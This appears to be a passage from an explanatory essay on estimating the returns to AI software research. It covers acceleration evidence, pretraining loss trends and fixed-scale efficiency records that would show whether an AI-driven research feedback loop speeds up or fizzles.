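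The choice of efficiency measure matters just as much. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image classifiers halved only every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Using that figure instead of Epoch's 9 months would lower r for computer vision from 1.44 to about 0.9 (own calculation).

Research effort and progress also affect each other, because organisations hire more researchers when a field looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but didn't find a satisfactory one.

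Effort and efficiency tend to grow together, so the data can determine the ratio p/β without determining either number. The two series in the Bloom data have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations are worth only about three for separating p from β. This limitation matters little under the straight line, but under GATE's function, it would remain uncertain where acceleration ends even if r were measured perfectly.

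### Does faster progress show that r is holding up?

AI has improved faster in recent years, which might suggest that returns aren't falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe but use different amounts of computation, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computation adds. The paper attributes any further gain at the frontier to better algorithms.

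By this method, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. The range is wide mainly because estimates of how much computation helps differ between the Llama families. If the number of researchers grew 2.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the shortcut would give an r of 2.0, with a range from 0 to 4.3 (own calculation). That range includes values at which the loop would fizzle immediately and values at which it would be more explosive than any in Forethought's simulations.

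Ho and colleagues also found that frontier capabilities improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, but their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses later data and puts the figure at 1.9. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

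Progress seems to have sped up in a single step at each company rather than steadily. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its step. A single new training method that reached the two companies at different times would explain this at least as well as a feedback loop would.

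A more dramatic series appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main training run. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce the same sudden change in slope with no change in r. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

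Loss also misses much of what "software" includes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after the main run. Someone who estimated r from loss would conclude that the research between those two models achieved almost nothing. In 2026 the opposite happened, and OpenAI's loss showed a sharp break while the capability indices showed none. METR researchers suggest the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

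Output data alone cannot determine r, even if the data are perfect, because the pace of progress also depends on how fast research effort grows. If r is 1.2 and effort grows 2.5-fold a year, software improves threefold a year. If AI agents then raise the growth of effort to fivefold a year while r drops to 0.9, software improves 4.3-fold a year (own calculation). Progress would be faster in the second case, even though a loop with an r of 0.9 would slow down.

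Something like this could be happening now. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Software progress therefore doesn't look exhausted. But AI was also doing a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research, so research effort was probably rising steeply too.

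Outsiders can't yet check how much each contributed. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A problem whose limit is known

An AI-generated proof has fixed the ceiling for one problem in computing, matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that AI-generated proofs from OpenAI lowered it to 2.258 and then to 9/4, or 2.25, in the autumn of 2026. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method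 can do better, with the value of the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. Progress towards the limit was uneven. Strassen covered a quarter of the distance in one step, the next 55 years covered 59%, and AI covered the last 16% within weeks (own calculation). In 2024, returns seemed to be running out near 2.37, above the true limit, while many researchers expected a limit of 2, which was too low. But one problem is weak evidence about AI software as a whole. Research effort presumably jumped when OpenAI applied AI to the problem, so the sudden finish doesn't show that returns had stayed high. The exponent also describes only how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and a lower one need not make practical computing any faster. And AI software has many parts, so even if each improved in sudden jumps, overall progress could still be smooth.

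### What a useful record would contain

To tell the rules apart, an AI company would have to record both research effort and efficiency gains, at a fixed scale of hardware, over several orders of magnitude. Davidson uses invented numbers to show why the scale must be fixed. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it records a 3.3-fold gain. But some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and in a software-only loop the runs can't grow. The company should instead train a model with its 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

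Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. But with the invented numbers, it lowers r by 24%, nearly as much as the straight line does over 3 OOMs (own calculation). If training runs stopped growing, this upward bias would disappear from the company's estimates, and r would appear to fall even if software were far from its ceiling.

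In a small fixed-scale test, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained models on up to 10^19 operations, using public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, software improved by 1.6 OOMs in six years, compared with 4.7 OOMs at the sixfold annual rate in Ho and colleagues' work (own calculation). The gap could come from the small scale, methods that companies keep secret, or improvements made after pretraining.

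Records of effort are starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much research AI does and how the company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job by its purpose and the hours of chip time it uses. They want the log to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show how much computation went to experiments and how much to running AI researchers. They think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

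The record has to cover several OOMs because different rules can produce the same early decline. Suppose it showed r falling from 1.2 to 0.87 over 3 OOMs. Four of the rules could explain that, each with a different ceiling:

| Rule | Distance to the ceiling at the start | OOMs before acceleration ends | r after 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's function | 5.5 OOMs | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| Curve, k = 1/2 | 6.4 OOMs | 1.9 | 0.56 |
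| Straight line | 11 OOMs | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Curve, k = 2 | 20 OOMs | 1.8 | 0.68 |

*Own calculation: p = 0.3, with each ceiling chosen so that r is 1.2 at the start and 0.87 after 3 OOMs.*

Acceleration ends at almost the same point under all four rules, even though their ceilings are up to 15 OOMs apart. A forecaster who wants to know when the loop stops accelerating would therefore learn more from the slope of r than from a better estimate of the ceiling. If r starts at 2.4 and falls by the same 27%, acceleration ends after 5.2 to 7.2 OOMs (own calculation). The rule matters more in this case because the forecaster has to extrapolate further. A third measurement, after 5 OOMs, would distinguish GATE's function from the other rules, but it would barely separate the straight line from the k = 2 curve.

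A fall in r could also come from a shortage of experiments. Companies could test for this by giving randomly chosen research teams extra AI labour or extra computing power. The teams with extra labour would provide a direct estimate of p, and choosing them at random would keep the estimate from being skewed by effort going to the most promising research. If p fell over time while extra computing power became more valuable, scarce experiments would be a better explanation than a nearby ceiling.

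Data from the loop itself would come too late. With Forethought's median values and the straight-line rule, the first 3 OOMs would take about 3.4 months, and acceleration would have ended more than a month before that (own calculation). But software has already gained nearly 3 OOMs since GPT-2. Companies that still have their old training recipes could rerun them on a fixed budget, as Patel and Han did with public ones, and compare the gains with their own records of staff and computing power. The change in r would be hard to detect, because if r falls in a straight line to a ceiling now 14 OOMs away, it fell by only 18% over the last 3 OOMs (own calculation). Davidson has called on AI companies to publish their efficiency gains at fixed scale.
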